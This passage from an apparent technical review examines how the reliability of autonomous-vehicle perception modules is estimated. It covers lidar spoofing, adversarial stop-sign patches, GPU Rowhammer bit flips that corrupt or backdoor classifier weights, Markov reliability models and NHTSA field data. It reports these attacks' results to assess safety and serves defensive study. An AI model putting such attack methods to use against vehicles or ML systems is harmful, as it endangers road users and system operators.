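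With the Livox lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With the Hesai lidar, which marks its own pulses to tell them apart from others, the attack made no measurable difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the frames with or without it. An attack can therefore have a "success rate" of 50 percent without causing any additional errors. To estimate p′, a study also has to report how often the same detector fails without an attack, as this one does.

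Missed objects do not always lead to a crash. According to the 2025 review, hiding an object from lidar leads to a collision when the car relies mainly on lidar, the attack is nearly continuous, and the object is close and moving. Separately, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when it was. The vehicle used a conventional program that groups nearby lidar points, so this crash involved no learned detector. They also note that commercial robotaxis may have their own defences.

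Attacks on memory can raise the error rate much further. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses parts of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring parts. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used this attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, to flip single bits in five image classifiers that store their weights as 16-bit numbers. The classifiers' average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from 71.3 percent to below 0.1 percent.

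These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, and only two of the four flips tested did such damage. Those two changed the highest bit of a weight's exponent, while the other two changed less significant bits and lowered accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. None of the flips the team found could change the most harmful bit in models with 32-bit weights. The attack also required the card's error correction to be off.

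With p′ close to 1 instead of 0.240, the 2025 model gives a single module without scheduled resets a reliability of about 0.47, down from 0.848. Resets every 300 seconds would raise this to about 0.85. The change would barely affect a three-module system as long as two modules stay healthy. If the third module is always wrong, the vote fails whenever either healthy module is wrong, which happens on (2 − α)p, or 10.3 percent, of inputs. The system's score is then 0.897, within the range the model allows for a p′ of 0.240. The higher p′ matters once a second module is compromised, because two modules that are always wrong would outvote the healthy one every time.

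A skilled attacker may prefer to keep p′ low. In the Belgian traffic-sign test that Machida analysed, 45 of 2,520 images were stop signs. An attack that made a classifier miss every stop sign and nothing else would raise its overall error rate by less than two percentage points. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which bit flips inserted backdoors, which make a model fail only on inputs that the attacker chooses. An average over all signs is a poor measure of such attacks, so p′ would have to be measured separately for the signs and objects that matter most.

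### Whether one attack fools several modules

An attack is transferable if it also fools models other than the one it was built for. A transfer rate resembles α but usually isn't the same number, because α depends on which inputs the models get wrong together. One of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tested fooled its original detector in 87 percent of frames and the six other detectors in 39 percent on average. If both figures refer to the same printed signs, the original detector and another detector were wrong together in 26 to 39 percent of frames on average, which puts α between 0.30 and 0.45. Independent errors would give an α of 0.39, which is within that range, so we can't tell from the published rates whether the detectors tended to fail on the same frames. The researchers' raw results could show this.

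Majority voting would not help much. If three detectors each miss the sign in 39 percent of frames, a majority misses it in 34 percent of frames when their errors are independent and in 39 percent when their errors are identical. The attack is damaging because it raises all three error rates at once, which cannot be represented by a model in which modules become compromised one at a time.

On the commercial cars, no attack transferred between cars. Of the six stop-sign attacks, two fooled one car and none fooled the other car that reads stop signs. This suggests that the same attack might be less likely to fool modules from different manufacturers together than to fool several research models together. But the two cars also have different cameras and different software around the detector, so the result does not isolate the effect of using different models.

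Modules that share a sensor can fail together when that sensor is attacked. At 60 km/h, the attack on the Livox lidar removed at least 97 percent of the pedestrian's lidar points at distances beyond 20 metres. Every network using this lidar would lack the same points, whatever its design, so α for the missed pedestrian would be close to 1. Adding a camera module to two lidar modules would not solve this under majority voting, because the two lidar modules would outvote it. With three modules on three different types of sensor, an attack on one type would leave a majority unaffected.

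Memory attacks can compromise modules separately or all at once. One flipped weight affects one model, which fits the assumption that modules become compromised one at a time. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes a newer attack, GeForge, that caused 1,171 bit flips on one graphics card and 202 on another, compared with the eight that Lin and colleagues found. On the first card, it gave the attacker full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control could corrupt every module on the computer, and also the voter and reset mechanism unless those run on separate, protected hardware.

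Error correction is no longer a complete defence. NVIDIA had recommended it against GPUHammer, but in August 2026 a team including all three GPUHammer researchers published GPUThor, an attack that defeats it on four workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack also takes over the host computer. An estimate of α based on flipping weights in one model at a time would not account for such a takeover.

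### How long the effect lasts

The duration of an attack on a sensor depends mostly on how the vehicle moves. A car takes three seconds to go from 70 to 20 metres away from a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and 18 seconds at 10 km/h. Sato and colleagues could sustain one attack on a stationary lidar for more than 100 seconds, and outdoors they hid a parked car for 15 seconds with a 98 percent success rate. These times are all far shorter than the 1,523 seconds assumed for a compromised module in the 2025 model.

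The object that causes the errors can stay in place much longer than the errors last. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that mirror-like surfaces can hide objects from lidar or create phantom ones, which led to hazardous driving in tests with Autoware. A mirror or a patched sign needs no power, and until somebody removes it, it affects every passing vehicle for a few seconds. A commuter would pass it at nearly the same times every day, so exponential waiting times poorly describe when its effects return.

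Lin and colleagues measured how accurate models were after a bit flip corrupted their weights. The damaged models still gave answers, but nearly all of them were wrong. The study did not measure how long such a model runs before it crashes. Estimating the mean time to failure in the three-state model therefore requires a different test, in which researchers leave a compromised module running and record when it stops.

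### From success rates to hourly rates

A success rate has no unit of time, so it can't be used directly as a rate of compromise. The conversion needs the number of attempts:

successful attacks per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that succeed

The average time between successful attacks is one divided by this rate. The table below uses hypothetical attack frequencies and two success rates from above, 6.7 percent for the sign attacks on commercial cars and 96 percent for the lidar attack at 20 to 30 metres.

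| The vehicle meets an attack | Time between successes at 6.7% | Time between successes at 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 15 hours | 1 hour |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 15,000 hours | 1,040 hours |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 1.5 million hours | 104,000 hours |

Laboratory tests narrow down how often an attack succeeds but not how often attacks occur, because the researchers decide when to attack. The two success rates differ by a factor of 14, while the assumed frequencies differ by a factor of 100,000. At a success rate of 6.7 percent, attackers would have to try about once every 100 seconds to succeed every 1,523 seconds on average.

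An average success rate can also misrepresent the risk to a particular vehicle. Under the same attack, one of the commercial cars failed in every run and another in none. Averaging the two would obscure the fact that owners of the vulnerable model face nearly all of the risk. A single attack on a road can also cause many failures that are not independent. If 1,000 cars of the vulnerable model pass one patched sign, all 1,000 can fail.

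GPUHammer comes closest to measuring a time to compromise. Fifty attempts took about 30 minutes per model, or 36 seconds each. With the more thoroughly studied of the two harmful bit flips, the models lost on average a fifth of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 percent after eight, which takes about five minutes. If an attacker could repeat this after every reset and needed five minutes on average, a single module reset every 300 seconds would be healthy about 63 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent in the 2025 model.

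These five minutes begin only after the attacker has gained access to the graphics card and found bits that can flip. The attacker also has to run a program on the card that holds the victim's model. This can happen in a data centre where several customers share a card, and cloud operators are most at risk, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. A car's perception computer would not normally run strangers' programs, so an attacker would first have to break into it another way, which could take far longer than the bit flips. The attack also depends on the card, since the Toronto team found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards.

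Wen and colleagues similarly interpret their 1,523 seconds as the time an adversary needs to exploit a vulnerability and harm the module without crashing it. This leaves out the time before an adversary appears, so the published reliabilities describe a system under permanent attack. If the single-module reliability of 0.848 applied during only 1 percent of operating time and the module was healthy for the rest, its overall reliability would be 0.936, almost the same as without attacks.

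### Weighting errors by how often they would occur

Attack studies look for inputs that cause errors, but many of those inputs may never occur in ordinary use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a method that takes this into account. It divides all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell i, it then estimates the share of real inputs that fall there, wᵢ, and the classifier's error rate on random inputs from that cell, eᵢ. The overall error rate is the weighted sum:

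error rate = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ

A simplified example with four large cells shows the calculation for a traffic-sign classifier. The numbers are invented.

| Condition of the sign | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Wet | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| In glare | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Dirty or covered in stickers | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.3% |

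The unweighted average of the four error rates is 24 percent, because it gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones. The weighted average, 5.3 percent, is an estimate of p for an unchanged module.

The same table could help estimate α if researchers tested several modules on the same cells. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates and the two make independent errors within each cell. Both are then wrong on 1.5 percent of images, so α is 0.28, whereas it would be 0.053 if their errors were independent overall. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect.

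In practice, cells have to be much smaller. Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells for a toy problem in which each input is just two numbers. Photographs would need far too many, so they compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, used these to estimate how common the image is, and tested a random sample of cells. They applied the method to an object detector for a simulated underwater robot and to a traffic-sign detector on a real wheeled robot. They also trained a version of the traffic-sign detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. This lowered average precision on ordinary images from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

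The results for three toy datasets suggest that the method can underestimate errors. Its estimates were 0.49, 0.83 and 0.52 percent, while the classifiers' error rates on ordinary test data were 1.8, 8.0 and 0.8 percent. One likely reason is that the method treats the classifier's most frequent answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled examples, so a cell in which the classifier always gives the same wrong answer counts as free of errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in regions where the classifier performs very badly.

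The confidence limits also look too narrow. The published upper limit for the first toy dataset is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. This limit matches the estimate plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the listed number is a variance, the upper limit should be about 0.88 percent.

The weights describe ordinary use, and an attacker can change them. In the example above, suppose vandals put stickers on enough clear signs to raise the last row from 2 to 12 percent of images. The error rate rises from 5.3 to 11.2 percent, although the module is still healthy. An attacker who covers a particular stop sign raises the error rate at that junction to 60 percent. The method can calculate these error rates from the new weights, but it cannot predict them from data collected before the attack.

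Researchers could also run the method on a module with corrupted weights, which would give a p′ that reflects how often each kind of input occurs. The method would still not estimate the times to compromise, failure or recovery. It covers only wrong labels, not errors in an object's position, late detections or lost tracks, all of which can matter to a moving vehicle.

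## Recorded driving data: from perception errors to crashes, and the source of the 1523-second figure

Many perception errors are harmless. Briefly missing a car on an otherwise empty stretch of road, or missing one that is pulling away, usually causes no crash. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye used recorded driving data to estimate how often an error does cause a crash. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision of the whole vehicle. Their worked example gave 1,523 seconds, which the three-state papers later adopted as the mean time to compromise.

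### Errors multiplied by dangerous situations

The model has one central equation:

crash rate = rate of severe perception errors × probability of a dangerous traffic situation

An error is severe if it changes the planning software's decision, for example by preventing necessary braking, and could lead to a crash with serious or fatal injuries. A situation is dangerous if a severe error in it will cause a collision. Every severe error in a dangerous situation therefore counts as a crash in the equation.

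For the traffic part of the equation, Oboril and colleagues used 150 hours of German highway driving from highD, a drone-recorded dataset. They counted a situation as dangerous when the vehicle ahead was braking or the time to collision was below five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
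| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 19.9% |

The paper gives the total as 0.176, which is the probability for the middle speed range alone, but its later results use the correct total of 0.199. Because cars spend most of their time in the middle range, it contributes more to the crash rate than the slowest range, which has the highest risk per hour. The paper incorrectly names the slowest range as the main contributor.

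Multiplying the two quantities assumes that they are independent. Heavy rain could break this assumption by both causing detectors to miss more vehicles and making traffic more dangerous. The true crash rate would then be higher than the product.

### The sum behind 1,523 seconds

To measure perception errors, the researchers ran PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of driving recordings published by Lyft. The detector finds about 90 percent of objects. It made three severe misses, which together lasted 17 of the 25,200 frames.

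Seventeen frames in 1.4 hours is 12.1 per hour. The paper prints "12.1 errors/second", which is impossible because the recordings contain only five frames per second. Multiplying by the traffic probability gives

12.1 × 0.199 = 2.4 crashes per hour

or one every 1,490 seconds, within 3 percent of the published 1,523. For comparison, the paper calculates from German accident statistics that human drivers have a severe highway accident about once in 130,000 hours. A car with this detector would crash about 300,000 times as often.

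Oboril and colleagues present the result as an illustration of the method and expect real vehicles, with several kinds of sensors, to do much better. The Lyft data lacked detailed speeds, so they made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They found no sufficiently large public perception dataset for highways, so they combined perception errors from one kind of road with traffic from another.

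The 1,523-second figure is also based on only three misses. If misses occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 per 1.4 hours. This uncertainty alone gives a range of about 520 to 7,400 seconds.

Counting frames instead of misses further shortens the estimated time between crashes. A rate of three misses per 1.4 hours, multiplied by 0.199, would give a crash about every 8,400 seconds. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one 500-frame miss has the same error rate in their model as 100 five-frame misses, although the danger differs greatly. They did consider duration for false alarms, and left these out of the highway study because a phantom object would cause a severe crash only if it kept the car braking hard for more than a second. But a missed vehicle counts fully after one frame, or a fifth of a second.

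### From vehicle crashes to compromised modules

Mendonça and colleagues were the first to use the figure in a three-state model. They called it a "mean time between faults" and used it as the average time before a healthy module becomes compromised. Wen and colleagues then used it for both that time and the time from compromise to failure, and cited Oboril and colleagues for both, although the original paper estimates neither.

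The difference matters because the lidar detector was healthy throughout the Lyft recordings. Nobody had attacked it or damaged its weights, and a freshly loaded copy would miss the same 17 frames. In a three-state model, these errors belong in p, the error probability of a healthy module. Using them to set the time to compromise counts them twice, since p already includes ordinary mistakes. The 1523-second figure also depends on the 19.9 percent probability of dangerous traffic, which does not affect how soon a module's memory becomes corrupted.

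If each severe miss counted as a brief compromise, the average time between compromises would be 1,680 seconds, which happens to be close to 1,523. But each miss lasted only 1.1 seconds on average, so the module would be compromised 0.07 percent of the time, compared with half the time in the 2025 model without scheduled resets.

Hardware faults would give a very different number. Oboril and colleagues' model can include them as a separate part of the error rate, but their example does not. In a related paper discussed below, some of the same researchers expect hardware errors at a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, presumably per hour, which would mean one error in 10 to 100 million hours.

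### From 1,523 seconds to eight

A 30-second simulated drive would rarely include a compromise if compromises came every 1,523 seconds on average. The chance of at least one is about 2 percent. For their 2025 driving simulation, Wen and colleagues therefore shortened the time. They rounded 1,523 seconds to 0.4 hours, divided it by the 1.4 hours of Lyft recordings and applied the ratio to a 30-second run:

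0.4 / 1.4 × 30 s = 8.6 s

They set the mean time to compromise to 8 seconds. But the ratio behind this figure has no physical meaning, because the average time between events doesn't depend on the length of the recording. With 14 hours of recordings and the same error rate, the average would still be 0.4 hours, but the formula would give less than one second.

The 8 seconds are better understood as a choice for an accelerated test, in which modules become compromised about 190 times as often as in the mathematical model. Such tests are common in reliability engineering and can show whether a reset mechanism works when modules are compromised this often, but not how many collisions resets would prevent per hour of ordinary driving.

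The time to failure was also twice the time to compromise in the simulation, but the two are equal in the mathematical model. For a single module without scheduled resets, doubling the time to failure lowers the calculated reliability from 0.848 to 0.819.

### Which conclusions survive another value

Both teams acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. Mendonça and colleagues write that most parameters are hard to find in the literature and that they estimated some to demonstrate the model. Wen and colleagues call the two times "naturally hard to estimate and highly scenario-dependent" and vary the time to compromise from 100 to 7,000 seconds. They interpret the time to compromise as the time an attacker needs, which fits the model, but the Lyft recordings involved no attacker and so do not support any particular value.

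The table shows how the value affects a single module, using the 2025 error rates and a fixed time of 1,523 seconds from compromise to failure.

| Mean time to compromise | No scheduled resets | Reset every 300 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| 1,523 s | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| 7,000 s | 0.905 | 0.932 |
| 100 hours | 0.936 | 0.935 |

Resets help a single module over the whole range that Wen and colleagues tested. They stop helping when the mean time to compromise reaches about 43 hours, because the half-second interruptions then start to outweigh the benefit. This limit also depends on how long a compromised module runs before crashing. If that time were also 100 hours, resets would raise the reliability in the last row from 0.848 to 0.935.

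Resets help less when a module takes longer to become compromised. They add seven percentage points at 1,523 seconds but less than three at 7,000. By the square-root formula given earlier, a module that takes a hundred times as long to become compromised also needs resets about a tenth as often.

The ranking of two modules above three is also less secure than it looks. With the printed formulas and no scheduled resets, three modules score higher than two once the time to compromise exceeds about 10,000 seconds, just beyond the tested range. This happens because the modules are then healthy most of the time, and the printed score for three healthy modules (0.989) is higher than for two (0.977). With the corrected score of 0.947 for three healthy modules, two modules still score higher even when compromise is rare, as long as skipped outputs count as successes.

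The six-module system of 2023 beats the four-module one only when the input is between 525 and 6,000 seconds. With just three misses in the data, the uncertainty runs from 520 to 7,400 seconds, which covers that whole range. Even if the crash figure were the right input, the data would not show which system is better.

### Following hazards on the road

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of what happens around the car and whether the car has detected it. The car starts in normal conditions. When a hazard appears, the car either detects it at once or misses it. A missed hazard may disappear, be detected late or end in an accident. The model also has a state for false alarms. The researchers came from Intel and City, University of London, and two of them, Buerkle and Oboril, had worked on the crash-rate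 model.

The highway recordings contain more than 16,000 hazards, again defined by a time to collision below five seconds. At 100 to 130 km/h, a hazard lasts 4.2 seconds on average, and the next begins about 18 seconds after it ends. Cars therefore spend about 19 percent of their time in hazards, close to the 17.6 percent that Oboril and colleagues found for the same speeds. Both studies used the same recordings, so the agreement only checks the data processing. Exponential distributions, which the model assumes, fit the times poorly. The researchers write that every distribution they tried would fail a formal test.

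The recordings contain no accidents caused by overlooked hazards, so the researchers had to assume those probabilities. In one case, the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and an overlooked hazard leads to an accident about once in 9,200 times. With about 160 hazards per hour, this gives

160 × 0.0001 × 0.000109 = 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour

or a 1.6 percent chance of an accident in 9,100 hours. The published figure is "almost 2%".

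In the earlier model, by contrast, every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a crash. If the car overlooked one hazard in 100, the rate the paper cites for a good detector, the hazard model would give 5,700 hours between accidents. The earlier model gives 1,523 seconds, or about 0.4 hours, for PointPillars. PointPillars is a worse detector, but most of the gap comes from the models' different assumptions about what happens after a miss. The 1,523-second figure is therefore uncertain even as a time between crashes.

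Safety monitors, which check the car's planned actions and can make it brake, have the largest effect in the hazard model. If they fail on one correctly perceived hazard in a million, the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeds 80 percent. The car meets about 1.5 million hazards in that time and relies on the monitors in nearly all of them, whereas a perception failure matters only in the few hazards that the car overlooks. The three-state papers do not model such monitors, and they assume that the nearest equivalents, the voter and the reset mechanism, never fail.

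Popov, Strigini, Buerkle and Oboril extended the approach in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). Their eight driving states are defined by whether a car is on an open road or at an intersection, moving fast or slowly, and braking or not. They use braking as a proxy for a hazard. They estimated how quickly cars move between these states from an Intel dataset of human driving. Some estimates are much more reliable than others because one transition occurs 2,066 times in the data and another only once. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Popov reports that perception failures affect safety differently in different braking states, which a single error probability cannot represent.

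### Adding a compromised state to the hazard model

Kosari, Popov and Roy (2023), in *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks on Perception*, added a compromised state similar to C. This state applies to the whole vehicle rather than to each module, and it can affect the safety monitors as well as perception. Attacks occur once every ten hours on average and half succeed, so the mean time to compromise is 20 hours, 47 times the value in the three-state papers. Recovery takes 10,000 hours on average. They state that the attack rate and success probability have no empirical basis.

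They compared five effects that an attack might have. Making the monitors fail ten times as often on correctly perceived hazards raised the chance of an accident within 100 hours from the baseline of 0.4 percent to 14 percent. Each of the other four effects barely changed it when applied alone. All five together raised it above 90 percent.

The baseline looks wrong, however. Without attacks, the accident rate is constant, so the chance of an accident should be almost 11 times as high after 1,100 hours as after 100. In the published table, it rises only from 0.42 to 0.46 percent. The numbers fit a model in which accidents almost stop once the first attack succeeds. This is probably because the researchers, by their own description, set the multipliers for inactive effects to 0 instead of 1, which would have left those risks unchanged. If so, the true baseline is about 2 percent after 100 hours,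 and tampering with the monitors makes an accident about seven times as likely, not 34 times. The effects that seemed negligible would also need to be recalculated, including the one that makes the car overlook hazards for 1,000 times as long.

### How long an error lasts

Popov and colleagues varied the average time the car overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds and found no visible effect on safety. This result follows from their model, which gives each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of leading to an accident, however long the car overlooks it. Popov nevertheless lists the result among the less obvious findings in his 2026 talk.

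The researchers also seem to have converted frames to seconds at the wrong rate. They estimated durations in frames from the Lyft recordings, which have five frames per second, but converted them at 25 per second, the rate of the drone video. At five frames per second, their 20, 40 and 80 frames would last 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Correcting this would not change the result, since they also tried delays ten times as long and again saw no effect.

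A different assumption makes duration very important. Suppose the car avoids a crash only if it notices the hazard within two seconds, and the time it takes to notice a hazard is exponentially distributed with mean d seconds. The probability of a crash is then e^(−2/d), which rises from 8 percent when d is 0.8 to 54 percent when d is 3.2.

The three-state models ignore duration too, since they score every input separately. This is unrealistic for the Lyft data, where the 17 missed frames out of 25,200 came in three runs. If frames were independent, there would almost certainly have been 17 separate misses.

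### When health states add something

Some models track only the condition of the hardware, not errors or traffic. Häring, Mopuru and colleagues (2023), in *Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis*, modelled two cameras, two radars, two lidars and two GPS units, each either working or failed, which gives 2⁸ = 256 states. The system fails permanently once both sensors of one type are down. The failure and repair rates are sample values. The researchers mention that a "degraded operational" condition, similar to state C, could be added, which would raise the number of states to 6,561.

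| Model | What the states describe | Main data needed | Treatment of error duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oboril and colleagues | No states, only probabilities | Severe misses and traffic recordings | Each frame counts separately |
| Popov and colleagues | Hazards and whether the car notices them | Hazard times, miss and accident probabilities | Included, but with no effect on accident probability |
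| Kosari and colleagues | Hazards and whether the vehicle is compromised | The same, plus attack and recovery rates | Included, with accident risks given per hour |
| Häring and colleagues | Which sensors work | Failure and repair rates | None, since the model has no errors |
| Wen and colleagues | Health of each module | p, p′, α and the times between states | Each input counts separately |

A health state adds nothing to a model of the brief errors in the Lyft recordings, because they end by themselves after about a second and a reset would not prevent the next one. A corrupted weight, however, persists from one hazard to the next. At 160 hazards per hour, a module that stays compromised for 1,523 seconds encounters about 68 hazards with a raised error rate, and a reset can shorten that period. A model without health states could include the extra errors in its average, but it could not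 be used to calculate the effect of resets.

The two approaches can be combined. Popov's talk uses a result by Bev Littlewood for systems that move between states and rarely fail. For such systems, the overall accident rate is approximately the average of the rates in each state, weighted by the share of time spent there, however those times are distributed. Each state could combine the modules' condition with the driving conditions, such as "one module compromised, braking at an intersection". Traffic recordings would supply the driving conditions, and fault injection would supply the error rates of compromised modules.

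The approximation fails if a crash usually follows soon after a compromise. In the 2024 CARLA tests, a car with a single damaged detector crashed in 27 of 30 short runs. The accident rate for such a car depends almost entirely on how often modules become compromised, and hardly at all on how long they would otherwise stay compromised. With a mean time to compromise of 1,523 seconds, the car would again crash about every 1,523 seconds.

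## Reports from deployed vehicles and robots: what the field record shows

Laboratory tests can measure what a damaged or deceived module does, but not how often modules in service become degraded. Field reports might supply those rates, because they cover faults that arose in use. But regulators collect the reports to find unsafe vehicles, and they rarely ask about the condition of individual modules.

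### What a fleet would have to log

To estimate the times in a three-state model, an operator would need five entries for every perception module:

- when it became degraded
- when the system or a person noticed
- when it stopped giving answers
- when it returned to normal service
- how many hours it ran, including the hours without any trouble

Suppose a camera module starts running at 8:00 and mud covers part of the lens at 10:00. The car detects the problem at 10:16 and takes the module offline at 10:18, and the module is clean and running again at 10:24. The module was healthy for 120 minutes, compromised for 18 and non-operational for 6, so it was compromised for 12.5 percent of the time. If the log counts the module as compromised only from 10:16, that share falls to 1.4 percent. If rain washes the mud off before 10:16, the log has no record of the compromised period.

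These entries give the times between state changes but not the error rates. To estimate p and p′, the operator also needs a sample of outputs paired with the correct answers. To estimate α, the operator needs every module's output for the same frames, which a log of only the voter's final output doesn't contain.

The table compares the main public sources on vehicles with the list.

| Source | Became degraded | Noticed | Stopped | Restored | Exposure |
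|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | No | Only if the car or driver reacted | End of automated driving | No | Miles |
| Federal crash reports | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recall reports | No | Date of the company's review | Date of restrictions | Date service resumed | Number of vehicles |
| Operators' crash comparisons | No | No | No | No | Miles |

No source has the first entry, and the dates in recall reports describe a whole fleet.

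### Disengagement reports

Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report each year how often automated driving ended because the technology failed or could not continue safely. These events are called disengagements. In the best-known early analysis, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues studied 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles and attributed 64 percent to the machine-learning system, which in their scheme covers both perception and driving decisions. The cars are long out of date, and the categories depend on manufacturers' short descriptions, which may list perception as the cause without making clear whether the module had a fault or met a difficult scene.

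*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) separates perception from other software problems in Waymo cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022 and had test drivers on board. Disengagements from general software problems became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. Perception disengagements showed no such improvement and, after a car's first 100 days or so, settled at a nearly constant rate of about one every four years.

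Four years is about 83,000 times as long as the 1,523 seconds in the three-state papers, but it can't replace the shorter figure. A perception disengagement here means that a camera, lidar or radar component failed to detect objects accurately. Like the misses in the Lyft recordings, such errors can come from healthy modules, in which case they belong in p. The count also leaves out every error that neither the driver nor the car reacted to. If drivers took over for one perception error in a thousand, a disengagement every four years would mean an error every day and a half.

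When measured by distance instead of days, perception disengagements became more frequent, especially in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. Worn or misaligned sensors could explain this, but so could sending high-mileage cars onto harder routes. Only the first explanation involves a fault in the car, so the two have different consequences for a three-state model.

The software results are a reason not to assume exponential times, which imply a constant rate of compromise, because the observed rate rose and then fell over several months. A model fitted to the early months would predict the later ones poorly. Jäger and colleagues did not know the cars' software versions, so they assumed that all the cars they compared ran the same version and received any updates together. With the version numbers, they could have checked whether problems began with a particular update.

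### Crashes with driver assistance engaged

A federal instruction called the Standing General Order requires US companies to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, about certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 reported crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal.

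The monthly count cannot be used to calculate how often perception is compromised. It isn't adjusted for how much people use the system, so it can rise just because they use it more. It also includes crashes in which perception played no part, such as when a car hits an object it detected correctly.

Redactions remove much of the detail that could distinguish these cases. In one crash, a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that the company's data show driver assistance was engaged, but the public version is redacted. The car could have misread the lane, planned a bad path or had a steering fault. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem about three more deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

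### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

One federal investigation directly concerns whether a car detects that its perception has become unreliable. It covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to identify when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

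NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The upgraded investigation covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from 2.4 million.

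In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash seven months after it happened and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The nine cases came to NHTSA's attention only because they ended in crashes, so three in nine is not an estimate of how often the new detector works.

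The nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the cameras become degraded. They would correspond to 90,000 episodes of undetected glare if one episode in 10,000 ends in a crash, but to nine million if one in a million does. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

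A camera module blinded by the sun still counts as healthy in the three-state papers, although in practice it behaves like a compromised one. The published models have no transition for detecting such a problem, whereas Tesla's design depends on software to detect it and a driver to then take over.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several resemble items on the logging list.

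| What NHTSA requested | What it could supply |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | How long the degradation goes unnoticed |
| Time from recognition to an alert, and from the alert to disengagement | How long the system keeps driving after noticing |
| Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector | How often it never notices |
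| Miles per month in each driving mode since July 2024 | Exposure |

False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose the cameras are degraded in 1 percent of driving minutes, and the detector recognises 90 percent of these but also raises an alarm in 1 percent of clear minutes. In 10,000 minutes, it gives 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real cases. NHTSA asked Tesla what trade-offs it had observed when it reduced unnecessary braking, and why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

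Even complete answers would leave gaps. The requests don't directly cover how often the detector raises an alarm on ordinary trips or how long the cameras take to recover. The mileage figures don't separate miles driven in glare or fog from other driving, so an analyst could estimate how long the system takes to detect a problem but not how often problems begin.

The original deadline was 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including the details of individual crashes. The time intervals and mileage were still due on 12 August. By that point, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of the case.

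### Whether Waymo's recalls name perception

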